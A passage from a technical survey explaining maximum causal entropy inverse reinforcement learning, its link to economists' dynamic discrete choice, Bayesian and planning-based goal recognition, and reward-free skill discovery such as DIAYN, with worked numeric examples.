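This can be solved backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, which at the last step is just its reward. The policy should maximise

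Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s)].

If we define V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), this expression equals V(s) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the distribution exp(Q − V). The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the best policy is exp(Q − V) and its value is V(s). One step earlier, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average V of the states it may lead to. Repeating this gives the soft value recursion:

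Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

It is "soft" because it uses ln Σ exp, a smoothed version of the maximum. Replacing ln Σ exp with an ordinary maximum gives the standard planning algorithm.

The 2008 formula implies a different first line, as Levine shows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

Here the values are exponentiated before averaging, so one excellent outcome can outweigh many poor ones. When an action has only one possible outcome, as in the taxi-driver model, the two lines are identical and the correction makes no difference.

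In the example, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, so V = ln(2.72 + 1.65) = 1.474. The probability of gambling is exp(0.5 − 1.474), or about 38%. This may seem high for a poor bet because the stakes are small on this scale. Doubling every payoff would lower it to 27%. An observer who sees the agent gamble now lowers the probability that it wants the payoff from 50% to 43%, whatever the result of the gamble.

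The policy can also be checked directly against the sum of expected reward and entropy:

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gamble 38% of the time | 0.811 | 0.663 | 1.474 |
| Gamble half the time | 0.750 | 0.693 | 1.443 |
| Gamble 85% of the time | 0.574 | 0.418 | 0.992 |

By this measure, the behaviour that the 2008 formula predicts is slightly worse than never gambling at all.

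Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the bias by splitting the entropy of a trajectory into two parts, causal entropy and the entropy of the transitions. Maximising their sum rewards an agent for choosing actions with uncertain outcomes. The gamble's outcome here has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and adding this to the gamble's value while keeping the true odds would raise the gambling rate from 38% to only 46%. The rest of the increase, to 85%, comes from letting the odds change.

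Ziebart and colleagues learn the weights with the same backward and forward passes, using the soft recursion and the true transition probabilities. They also prove that, among models that predict each action from past information alone, this one has the smallest worst-case prediction error (log loss) given the matched counts.

The correction does not address near-identical options. If the safe action were listed twice, the gamble's share would fall from 38% to 23%.

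### Tests, and agents with mistaken beliefs

The most direct test of the correction was a simulated chase on a four-by-four grid. Three agents took turns moving, and each attempted move succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Each agent was rewarded or penalised for sharing a square with each of the others. In each of six settings, Ziebart and colleagues trained the models on five sequences of 40 time steps and predicted the moves in a sixth. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the moves better than a model that weighted outcomes as the 2008 method did.

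The other two tests are less informative about chance events. One used five flawed flights, generated by adding noise to a helicopter controller designed for hovering. Maximum-margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, while maximum causal entropy learned one that performed at least as well as the demonstrations. The other test used simulated mechanics who tested and replaced parts until a car started. The maximum causal entropy model had to learn how the mechanics weighed the owner's costs, their own profit and the time taken. Even with a tenth of the training data, it predicted their actions better than a model based on past frequencies.

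All of these agents were simulated. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) also applied the approach to recorded behaviour, including several weeks of people walking indoors.

The recursion normally uses the true transition probabilities, which assumes that the agent knows them. This causes a problem with people that it doesn't cause with simulated agents, because people can be wrong about the odds. Someone who wrongly believes that the gamble wins 30% of the time values it at 1.5 and takes it 62% of the time. Someone who knows the odds but values the prize at 15 takes it equally often, so the choices alone can't separate a mistaken belief from a stronger desire.

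Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this by first watching people perform tasks whose goals are known. They fit the beliefs about cause and effect that make each person's actions most probable under the soft recursion, then use those beliefs to infer goals in new tasks. One known task isn't enough, because any action could be explained by a belief that it leads straight to the target. With several tasks, the same beliefs must explain actions aimed at different targets. In a study of 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the fitted beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

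### From a model of behaviour to a training objective

Levine's 2018 article derives both the error and its repair by treating decision-making as probabilistic inference. It adds a yes-or-no variable O to each time step and sets

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

Levine reads O = 1 as "this step was optimal". A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive, but subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting 5 in the example gives O = 1 a probability of 100% after a win, 1.8% after the safe action and 0.7% after a loss.

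Planning then means assuming that O = 1 at every step and inferring which actions the agent took. The probability of O = 1 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.007, or 10.6%, for the gamble and 1.8% for the safe action. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the gamble a posterior probability of 85%, the same as before.

This correctly infers what the agent probably did, given that things went well. It is a poor guide to what an agent should do, because an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. Conditioning on success also changes the odds of the gamble, which is why the win rate was 94%.

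Levine's fix is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here the family contains only trajectory distributions that keep the true transition probabilities and vary the policy. The transition probabilities cancel in the divergence between such a distribution and the posterior, so minimising the divergence means maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. This gives the soft recursion again, and the probability of choosing the gamble returns to 38%.

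The same quantity can also serve as an objective for training an agent:

J(π) = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))]

The temperature α sets the weight on randomness and corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann-rational model. As α approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. With this objective, the problem is forward rather than inverse, because a programmer supplies the reward and trains the policy. If training succeeds, an observer who knows the reward, the temperature and the environment can use the soft recursion to predict the exact probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

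Engineers adopted this objective, which underlies algorithms such as soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, because it keeps an agent exploring and leaves it with several ways of doing a task. Levine describes a four-legged robot rewarded for speed in any direction. Standard reinforcement learning teaches it to run in one arbitrary direction. With the entropy term, the best policy is to run in all directions with equal probability, which is a better starting point for learning to run somewhere in particular.

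### The economists' version

The economist John Rust arrived at the same recursion in 1987, more than twenty years before Ziebart and colleagues, by extending a standard model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. His approach is now called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show how closely the two approaches match.

The economic model represents whatever the analyst can't see, such as a gambler's mood for excitement on a given day, as an extra payoff ε(a) for each action. The person takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the extra payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the expected value of the best action is V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the probability that action a is best is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are the formulas for V and π in the soft recursion.

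In this model, the entropy term is the average hidden payoff of the actions the person chooses. When the person chooses action a, its hidden payoff averages −ln π(a | s). This is 0.47 for the safe action and 0.97 for the gamble, which is higher because the person takes a poor bet only when something else strongly favours it. Weighted by how often the person chooses each action, the average is 0.663, which is the entropy of the policy.

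What would be good for the person depends on whether the randomness comes from mistakes or from hidden payoffs. If the gambles were mistakes, taking the gamble away raises the person's average payoff from 0.811 to 1. If they reflected real hidden payoffs, taking it away lowers the average from 1.474 to 1. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about entropy for its own sake. They point to a possible answer from Matejka and McKay, in which entropy represents the cost of learning about the options, but that result covers only single choices.

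The equivalence holds only if the hidden payoffs add to the reward, follow the Gumbel distribution and are drawn independently at every step. The last assumption fails when, for example, a driver's bad mood lasts all day. Rawat and Rust explain that economists make these assumptions largely for convenience, because alternatives such as the normal distribution don't lead to simple formulas.

Both fields also estimate rewards in much the same way. Rust's method and the maximum-causal-entropy algorithm each have an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that solves the recursion. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the recursion repeatedly. Because ln π(a | s) equals Q − V, the observed choice frequencies give the differences between Q-values. In the example, ln(0.62/0.38) recovers the difference of 0.5 between the two actions. Some of the newest methods build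 on this shortcut.

### Neural-network rewards and current practice

The exact algorithm requires a complete list of states and known transition probabilities, and it must solve the recursion again after every change to the weights. This is impractical for a robot arm, whose joints can take any angle. A neural network can represent the reward, but the partition function Z then sums over too many trajectories to compute.

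Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates Z from a sample. It trains a policy alongside the reward, draws N trajectories from that policy, and weights each by how rarely the policy produces it:

Z ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(R(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ)

where q(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the policy. If q were exactly exp(R)/Z, every term in the sum would equal Z and a single trajectory would be enough. A policy that misses high-reward trajectories gives a bad estimate, so the algorithm keeps improving the policy as the reward changes. To save time, it runs only a few steps of policy training per reward update.

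The old problem recurs when outcomes are random. If q includes only the policy's action probabilities, the estimate in the gamble example converges to 18.46, the sum of the weights under the 2008 formula. Gleave and Toyer list guided cost learning as an approximation to the original maximum-entropy method.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, avoids estimating Z. It trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's, using a learned score f:

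D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Meanwhile, the policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. When the policy's steps become indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, D is one half everywhere, so f must equal ln π(a | s), or Q − V. In the example, f would be −0.47 for the safe action and −0.97 for the gamble. Since f already includes the normaliser V, there is no need to calculate V separately.

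f mixes the immediate reward with expectations about the future, so Fu and colleagues split it into a reward term and a term for the change in value between states. They prove that this recovers the reward, up to a constant, if outcomes are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. A related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, copies the behaviour without recovering a reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs. The policy from the imitation method failed completely, while an agent trained on the recovered reward learned a new way to crawl.

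Current practice depends on how much is known about the environment. Google Maps still plans routes over an explicit road network. Adversarial methods remain in use where the transition probabilities are unknown. In 2026 Lee, Sudhir and Wang used one to study readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. They fixed the reward for quitting at zero, which let them separate the appeal of the next chapter from the expected value of the rest of the story.

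Other recent methods learn directly from recorded transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combined Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating long-run values from individual steps. GLADIUS, another 2025 method, trains one network to estimate Q and another to estimate the expected value of the next state. The reward is the first estimate minus the discounted second one. Computing the softmax then requires summing only over the actions available in one state, and training the two networks replaces solving the recursion repeatedly. Like Lee and colleagues' method, GLADIUS requires the reward of one action in each state to be known.

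Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn from recorded transitions implicitly assume that people's beliefs match the true transition frequencies. Reddy and colleagues set out to relax this assumption. Even when learning from recorded transitions, predicting how someone would act after the environment changes requires a model of the new environment.

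## Modelling how people read the goals of others

The taxi studies tested whether a model could name a driver's destination correctly. Psychologists studying how people make such guesses compared a model's answers with people's answers, whether or not either was right. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), published three years before Ziebart and colleagues' taxi paper, proposed that people assume others act more or less rationally and reason backwards from the action to the goal. Researchers in automated planning later reached a similar formula by reusing software that searches for efficient plans.

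### Judging goals in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the proposal with short animations. A dot moved across a grid, 17 squares wide and 9 high, towards one of three targets marked A, B and C. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some displays it had a gap the dot could pass through. The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the targets. The animation paused partway along the path, and participants picked the most likely target and rated the other two relative to it.

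The models penalised each straight step by 1 and each diagonal step by √2. They applied the Boltzmann-rational formula to each step, much as Ramachandran and Amir did. The models differed in their assumptions about goals. The simplest had one fixed goal. The second allowed the goal to change after any step, with probability γ, and the third allowed a stop at some intermediate point. The last was a rule of thumb that uses only the latest movement, which is equivalent to the second model when γ is 1.

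The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average ratings in three experiments.

| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest movement counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

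In the first experiment, 16 people judged 99 displays. The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model because the two made similar predictions for most displays. They differed when the dot had gone around the wall despite a gap in it, and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb rated them about equal. If the dot then stepped clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

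The gap works like the unused trajectory τ₂ in the earlier partition-function example. The agent did not go through the gap, but its presence changed what people concluded from the agent's path. With a solid wall, the same early movements left A and B about equally likely.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which target the alien had in mind at an earlier point. A model in which the alien's goal never changes gives the same answer for every point on a path, which explains the two low scores.

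In the third experiment, 23 people watched up to four complete trips by the same alien, then predicted its route from a new starting point. They expected a stopover when earlier trips had passed through the same out-of-the-way square, and more strongly when the detour was large. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each stopover as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted arbitrary changes in future.

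No single assumption matched participants best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues noticed that in each experiment, the model closest to the participants also made the displayed paths most probable. They suggest that people choose both the kind of goal and the goal itself to fit the behaviour. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The mazes were also tiny, and participants had been told that the dots had goals.

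The same framework can predict when people choose to watch someone else. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which watching a better-informed player move cost less than moving themselves. Their model infers the other player's goal and estimates whether that player's next moves will reveal anything useful. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.83, about the same as the correlation between two halves of the participants. People watched for a step or two longer than the model predicted, perhaps to make sure the other player's last move hadn't been a mistake.

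### Plan recognition as planning

Baker and colleagues' method requires computing the value of every action in every state for every goal, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a problem with 10³⁰ states. A classical planner avoids most of that computation. Given a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their costs, it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at a low total cost.

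*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) used such a planner to filter a list of goals. For each goal, the planner finds the cost of the best plan overall and of the best plan that includes the observed actions in order. If the two costs are equal, the goal stays on the list. The plan can include other actions between the observed ones, so the method works even if the observer missed some. But the filter assumes perfect rationality, so a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal.

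Their next paper replaced the filter with a probability. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare the best plan that agrees with the observations O with the best plan that doesn't:

Δ(g, O) = c(g, O) − c(g, not O)

p(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(g, O)))

To get the two costs, the method adds a marker to the planning problem that becomes true once all the observed actions have happened in order. The planner runs once with the marker required to be true and once with it required to be false. Bayes' rule is then used to calculate the probability of each goal from these costs.

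In an example adapted from one of theirs, an agent starts on the bottom row of a grid and incurs a penalty of 1 for each move up, down, left or right. Target M is four squares directly above the starting square. Targets L and R are in the same row as M, two columns to its left and right. The observer sees the agent take one step up.

If the goal is M, the best plan costs 4 with that step and 6 without it, because the agent then has to step aside and come back. So Δ is −2 and, with β = 1, the likelihood is 0.88. If the goal is L or R, the best plan costs 6 either way, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. With equal priors, the posterior is 47% for M and about 27% each for L and R. The 2009 filter would have kept all three goals without ranking them, since each has an optimal plan that begins with a step up.

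In one of their tests, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer had seen half of the actions, the exact method always ranked the true word among the most likely, with an average of 2.2 words tied for first place. It took about 24 minutes per problem. A planner with a four-minute limit did equally well, while a greedy planner took 53 seconds but ranked the true word among the most likely only 54% of the time. Four of the six test domains used actions from optimal plans. The two with inefficient behaviour had only two and three candidate goals, so they are weak evidence that the method works when agents act inefficiently. A later paper, Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, extended the approach to chance outcomes and partly hidden states.

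### Three ways to normalise, and an inefficient actor

In the models of Baker and colleagues, Ramírez and Geffner, and Ziebart and colleagues, the likelihood of behaviour falls exponentially with wasted cost. Baker and colleagues compare each action with the other actions available in that square, whereas Ramírez and Geffner compare two best plans, and Ziebart and colleagues compare a route with all other routes.

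The difference shows in the grid example if the agent always takes one of the shortest routes. (At a cost of 1 per step and β = 1, Ziebart's partition function would be infinite on a large open grid.)

| Comparison | Chance of a first step up if the goal is M | If the goal is L or R | Posterior for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Best plan with the step, best plan without | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
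| All routes | 1 | 2/3 | 43% |

There are 15 shortest routes to L, and 10 of them begin with a step up, so counting every route gives that step a probability of two thirds. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula ignores such counts. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although their starting assumption implies one quarter. They accept this as an approximation that works when the best plans are unique or differ in cost. Bobu and colleagues' experiment, where people treated similar paths almost as one option, suggests that counting every route doesn't always describe people better.

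Now suppose the agent walks two squares to the right, until R is straight above it, and then walks back to where it started. This wastes four steps whatever the goal is, so Ramírez and Geffner's Δ is 4 for every target and the posterior returns to one third each. Ziebart's formula gives the same posterior because it depends only on where the agent started and where it is now.

With β = 1, the per-action formula gives 39% to R, 39% to M and 23% to L. The agent has just walked away from R, but the formula still gives R a higher probability than L because of the local normalisation that also causes label bias. There is one efficient move towards a target straight ahead and two towards a target off to the side, so a bad move gets a larger share of the probability when the target is straight ahead.

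These calculations all hold the goal fixed, so none of them treats turning back as a sign that the agent has given up on R. Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model allows for that explanation, but the agent may instead have wanted the same thing all along and not thought its plan through.

### Agents that plan only part of the way

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that the Boltzmann-rational model puts the mistakes in the wrong place. It describes an agent that knows the value of every action and sometimes slips when choosing. People often go wrong earlier, because planning is hard and they stop before they have found the flaw in a plan. Their model of such an agent works as follows:

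1. The agent draws a random search budget, the number of states it will consider before it acts.
2. It searches towards its goal, usually exploring the states that look cheapest but sometimes others.
3. When the budget runs out, it takes the partial plan it has and follows it without slips.
4. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to hypotheses that match the movements and drops those that don't. It extends a plan only when the agent's movements go past its end, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

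This model can also infer a goal from a failed attempt to reach it. In one test world, an agent collects single-use keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. Sometimes it spends its first key on a door near the blue gem without noticing that it needs two more keys from elsewhere, and can then never reach the gem. Ramírez and Geffner's method would rule out the blue gem at that point, because no plan that includes the mistake reaches it. A short-sighted planner is quite likely to make this mistake, so under this model the blue gem remains a good hypothesis.

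Eight people judged ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the bounded-planner model and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann model used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. On a path where the agent turned back for a second key, people and the bounded-planner model switched to favouring the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still favoured the yellow one, much as the per-action formula kept favouring R in the grid. This was a small pilot, and its Boltzmann model assumed a fixed goal, the assumption that had fitted Baker and colleagues' participants worst. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't test a Boltzmann model with changing goals, which would be a useful comparison.

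They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. A quarter of the way through the key-and-gem paths, the bounded-planner method was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that had access to the full paths in advance. By the three-quarter mark, the bounded-planner method was still at 74%, while the other had risen to 80%. The inefficient paths in this test came from the bounded-planner model, which favours the bounded-planner method. On paths produced by five people, that method was right 79% of the time with gems and 73% with lettered blocks at the three-quarter mark.

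The gain in speed is easier to establish. In a simulated computer network with 20 possible attacks, the method averaged 28 seconds per step. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning averaged 1,069 seconds and did no better than guessing, because its calculation had not converged.

### Goals that are not on a list

All of these methods choose from a finite list of goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognised as a limitation. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan, Kang, Mansinghka and Tenenbaum published a method that doesn't need such a list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as proposing new goals from statistics about subgoals and then weighing them by inverse planning.

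A language model can make the proposals instead. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a robot demonstrator's goal as a short Python program. The program examines the objects in a scene and returns a task for a planner, such as putting the utensils upright in the pot in order of size. In a different kitchen, the same program picks out different utensils and the planner finds new movements.

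A vision-language model writes candidate goals as programs after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner scores how probable the demonstrations would be under each goal, and the model uses the scores to write better candidates. The score allows for imperfect choices in both the order of operations and the physical movement. It also favours specific goals, since a vague one would make many other demonstrations equally reasonable. Success on new tasks was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than for vision-language planners that lack this inference.

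Ghose and colleagues depart further from the original formula. Their robot shares a kitchen with a person who may say something like "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and start fetching oats. A language model lists possible dishes as text and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. When the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the dish is high enough to justify an interruption, it asks a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. In cooking tasks, the method made fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language. However, the language model scores relevance without calculating how an agent with each goal would act, so the method does not separately model a cook who is inefficient or mistaken.

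*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes samples of a language model's reasoning about stacked blocks. In one, the model treated a single action as insufficient to separate the candidate goals and gave them all the same likelihood. In another, it narrowed 21 candidates to 8. Some of this reasoning resembles the 2009 filter in checking which goals an action is compatible with. As the grid example shows, a step compatible with three goals can still favour one of them, which this kind of check can miss.

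### Learning how the actor behaves

Another approach learns a policy for each goal instead of using a planner. In 2022, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to learn these policies and chose the goal whose policy best matched the observed actions. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, used neural networks, which can also handle continuous movements. Their method matched or beat earlier ones without a hand-written description of the domain, and in continuous settings it needed much less computing time and memory.

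Policies trained by reinforcement learning still describe an agent that pursues its goal efficiently. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who can walk to the grocery store by going north then east, or east then north, and always goes north first because that route passes a park. If she starts walking east, she is probably going to work. A model of efficient walking misses this, since both routes to the store take the same time. Changing β doesn't help either, because she goes north first out of a consistent preference, not carelessness.

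One solution is to learn each policy from examples of the actor's own behaviour. On a nine-by-nine grid with consistently biased routes, this method recognised goals almost perfectly, while the older Q-learning method had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of only 0.3 to 0.5. With inefficient behaviour, the new method's F1 score was about 0.1 to 0.3 higher. On a simulated robot arm, the gain reached about 0.4 with noisy movements, but with clean, efficient movements the new method only matched the Q-learning method or did slightly worse.

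The comparison mostly shows the value of data on the actor, because the older methods learned from rewards and were not trained on the biased routes. The new method needs labelled examples for every candidate goal, so it is again limited to a fixed list of goals. It scores each goal by the average squared difference between predicted and observed actions, which ranks the goals but does not produce a posterior. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one policy that takes the goal as an input, so that a new goal needs little further training.

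## Learning distinguishable skills without rewards

In the cases so far, an observer had to interpret existing behaviour. But a programmer can also train an agent so that its behaviour is easy to interpret. At the start of each episode, the agent receives an arbitrary label z, such as a number from 1 to 50. A second model, the discriminator, predicts the label from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward increases with the probability the discriminator assigns to the true label. The agent has no task, so this goal-inference term is essentially its whole objective.

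Learning without rewards is meant to give an agent a range of different behaviours, called skills, before anyone has chosen a task. Someone who later chooses a task can pick the most suitable skill, train it further, or have a second policy switch between skills.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) wanted to find everything an agent can do from a given state. They distinguished behaviours by their final states. If one behaviour always leads to state s₁ and two others always lead to s₂, the agent has two options, even if the last two behaviours take different paths to s₂.

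Mutual information between the label and the final state captures this. An agent that picks s₁ half the time and s₂ half the time has ln 2 nats of it, and exponentiating gives back the number of options, two. The highest mutual information an agent can achieve between its choices and the resulting states is called its empowerment. (A later case has a machine increase a person's empowerment instead of its own.)

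The mutual information between labels and states is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[ln p(z | s) − ln p(z)]

The difficult part is p(z | s), the goal posterior with a label in place of the goal. Bayes' rule gives it in principle, but the calculation needs the probability of reaching s under every label. Gregor and colleagues therefore train a discriminator q(z | s) to approximate it. Substituting q changes the average by a known amount:

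E[ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)] = I(S; Z) − E[KL(p(z | s) ‖ q(z | s))]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the discriminator's guess. It can't be negative, so the left side is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when the discriminator is exact. The quantity inside the average on the left becomes the agent's reward:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

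With N equally likely labels, the agent receives a reward of ln N for a correct and fully confident guess. A guess that spreads probability evenly across the labels gives zero reward, and a confident wrong guess can give a negative reward of any size.

In a first test, an agent with 30 labels moved around a grid that pushed it in a random direction after one step in five. It learned to finish in a different small area for each label. This version trained well only in simple worlds. When Gregor and colleagues replaced its linear functions with neural networks, learning failed unless they held the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned, and held the policy fixed for a while as the reward learned.

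They then tried a version without explicit labels, in which one network picks the actions and another infers them from the final observation. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, the agent reached 6.0 nats, or about 403 distinguishable end points. They also used this version to compare agents that react to what happens with agents that commit to a sequence of actions in advance, as earlier measures of empowerment had assumed. In a noisy four-room grid, the reacting agent had about 46 distinguishable end points and the committed one about 5. These noisy results may be underestimates, because *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that this version's reward is biased when outcomes are random, which can lead training to settle on a poor solution.

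### Diversity Is All You Need

The best-known version of the idea comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, usually shortened to DIAYN. Their discriminator looks at every state instead of only the last one, which gives the agent feedback throughout the episode. They also keep the labels equally likely, and they reward the agent for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. The full objective is

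I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The first term makes the states reveal the label. The second asks for varied actions across all the skills together. The third penalises actions that reveal the label by themselves, because an onlooker can't see an action that has no effect, such as a robot arm gripping a cup harder without moving it. Since I(A; Z | S) equals H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z), the objective simplifies to

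I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

The entropy term is meant to push the skills apart. If two skills occupy neighbouring areas, a random step can take the agent from one into the other, and the discriminator will then misidentify the skill. A skill can therefore act randomly and remain identifiable only if it has plenty of space around it.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a label z and keep it for the whole episode.
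2. Act according to the policy π(a | s, z) and record the states.
3. Give each step the reward ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).
4. Update the policy to increase this reward plus α times the entropy of its actions, with α = 0.1.
5. Update the discriminator to give the true labels a higher probability in the recorded states.

Step 4 is control, since it holds q fixed and solves the maximum-entropy problem from Levine's article, with the discriminator's log-probability as the reward. Step 5 is inference, since it moves q towards the posterior that Bayes' rule would give for the current policy. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) presents much the same loop as a general template for this family of methods.

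When the labels are equally likely, −ln p(z) is a constant, but it still affects what the agent learns. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, so an agent that could end the episode by falling over would learn to fall over immediately.

Like DIAYN, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning alternates between fitting a reward and solving a control problem, but it fits the reward to explain demonstrated behaviour. DIAYN has no demonstrator and recovers no prior intent. A skill label such as 7 has no meaning when training starts, and the agent's behaviour changes until an observer can infer the label from it.

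### The two-goal example with labels

The earlier example with two goals and three trajectories shows the difference. Suppose the agent still chooses trajectories with the probabilities from that example, and the two goals now serve as equally likely labels. With an exact discriminator, the rewards are:

| Trajectory | Posterior for goal 2 | Reward if the label is goal 1 | Reward if the label is goal 2 |
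|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.63 | −0.29 | +0.23 |
| τ₂ | 0.19 | +0.49 | −0.99 |
| τ₃ | 0.63 | −0.29 | +0.23 |

For τ₁ under goal 2, the reward is ln(0.627/0.5) = 0.23 nats. The average reward over both labels and all trajectories is 0.085 nats, which is the mutual information. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when the two labels never lead to the same trajectory. A poor discriminator makes the average too low. If it always put 90% on the more likely label, the average reward would be −0.11 nats.

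When the agent trains on these rewards alone, with α = 0.1, it comes to choose τ₂ more than 99.9% of the time under goal 1. Under goal 2 it chooses τ₁ and τ₃ equally often, because they give the same reward and the entropy term favours using both. After this single round, once the discriminator has been updated on the new behaviour, the average reward is about 0.69, almost the maximum.

In the original example, τ₃ earned no reward under either goal. The trained agent takes it half the time under goal 2, because the original rewards no longer affect its behaviour and τ₃ identifies the label just as well as τ₁ does.

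### What the skills turned out to do

Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on several simulated robots. A two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant, whose observations have 111 dimensions, learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line.

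They then scored each skill on the robot's standard task, which the agent had not been trained on. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, but a hopper can score that by standing still for the whole episode. Algorithms trained on the task typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. Some half-cheetah skills also did well by running forwards. No ant skill scored above 1,000 by running forwards, and an ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000.

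The skills were more clearly useful as a starting point. For each of the three robots, the researchers took the skill that scored best on the task and trained it further with the task reward. It learned faster than a randomly initialised policy, although the comparison doesn't count the time spent learning the skills. They also trained a controller that chose a new skill every 10 or 100 steps, and it learned to get the half-cheetah over hurdles and take the ant through a series of waypoints, where standard algorithms did poorly. On the ant task, results improved when the discriminator was given only the robot's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went. That restriction gives the agent a hint about the task, which weakens the claim that it needs no supervision.

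Fixing the label probabilities also mattered. If the agent can learn them, as in Variational Intrinsic Control, it picks the labels that are already easy to recognise more often and gets little practice with the others. With learned probabilities, the effective number of skills, e raised to the entropy of the labels, fell by a factor of about ten.

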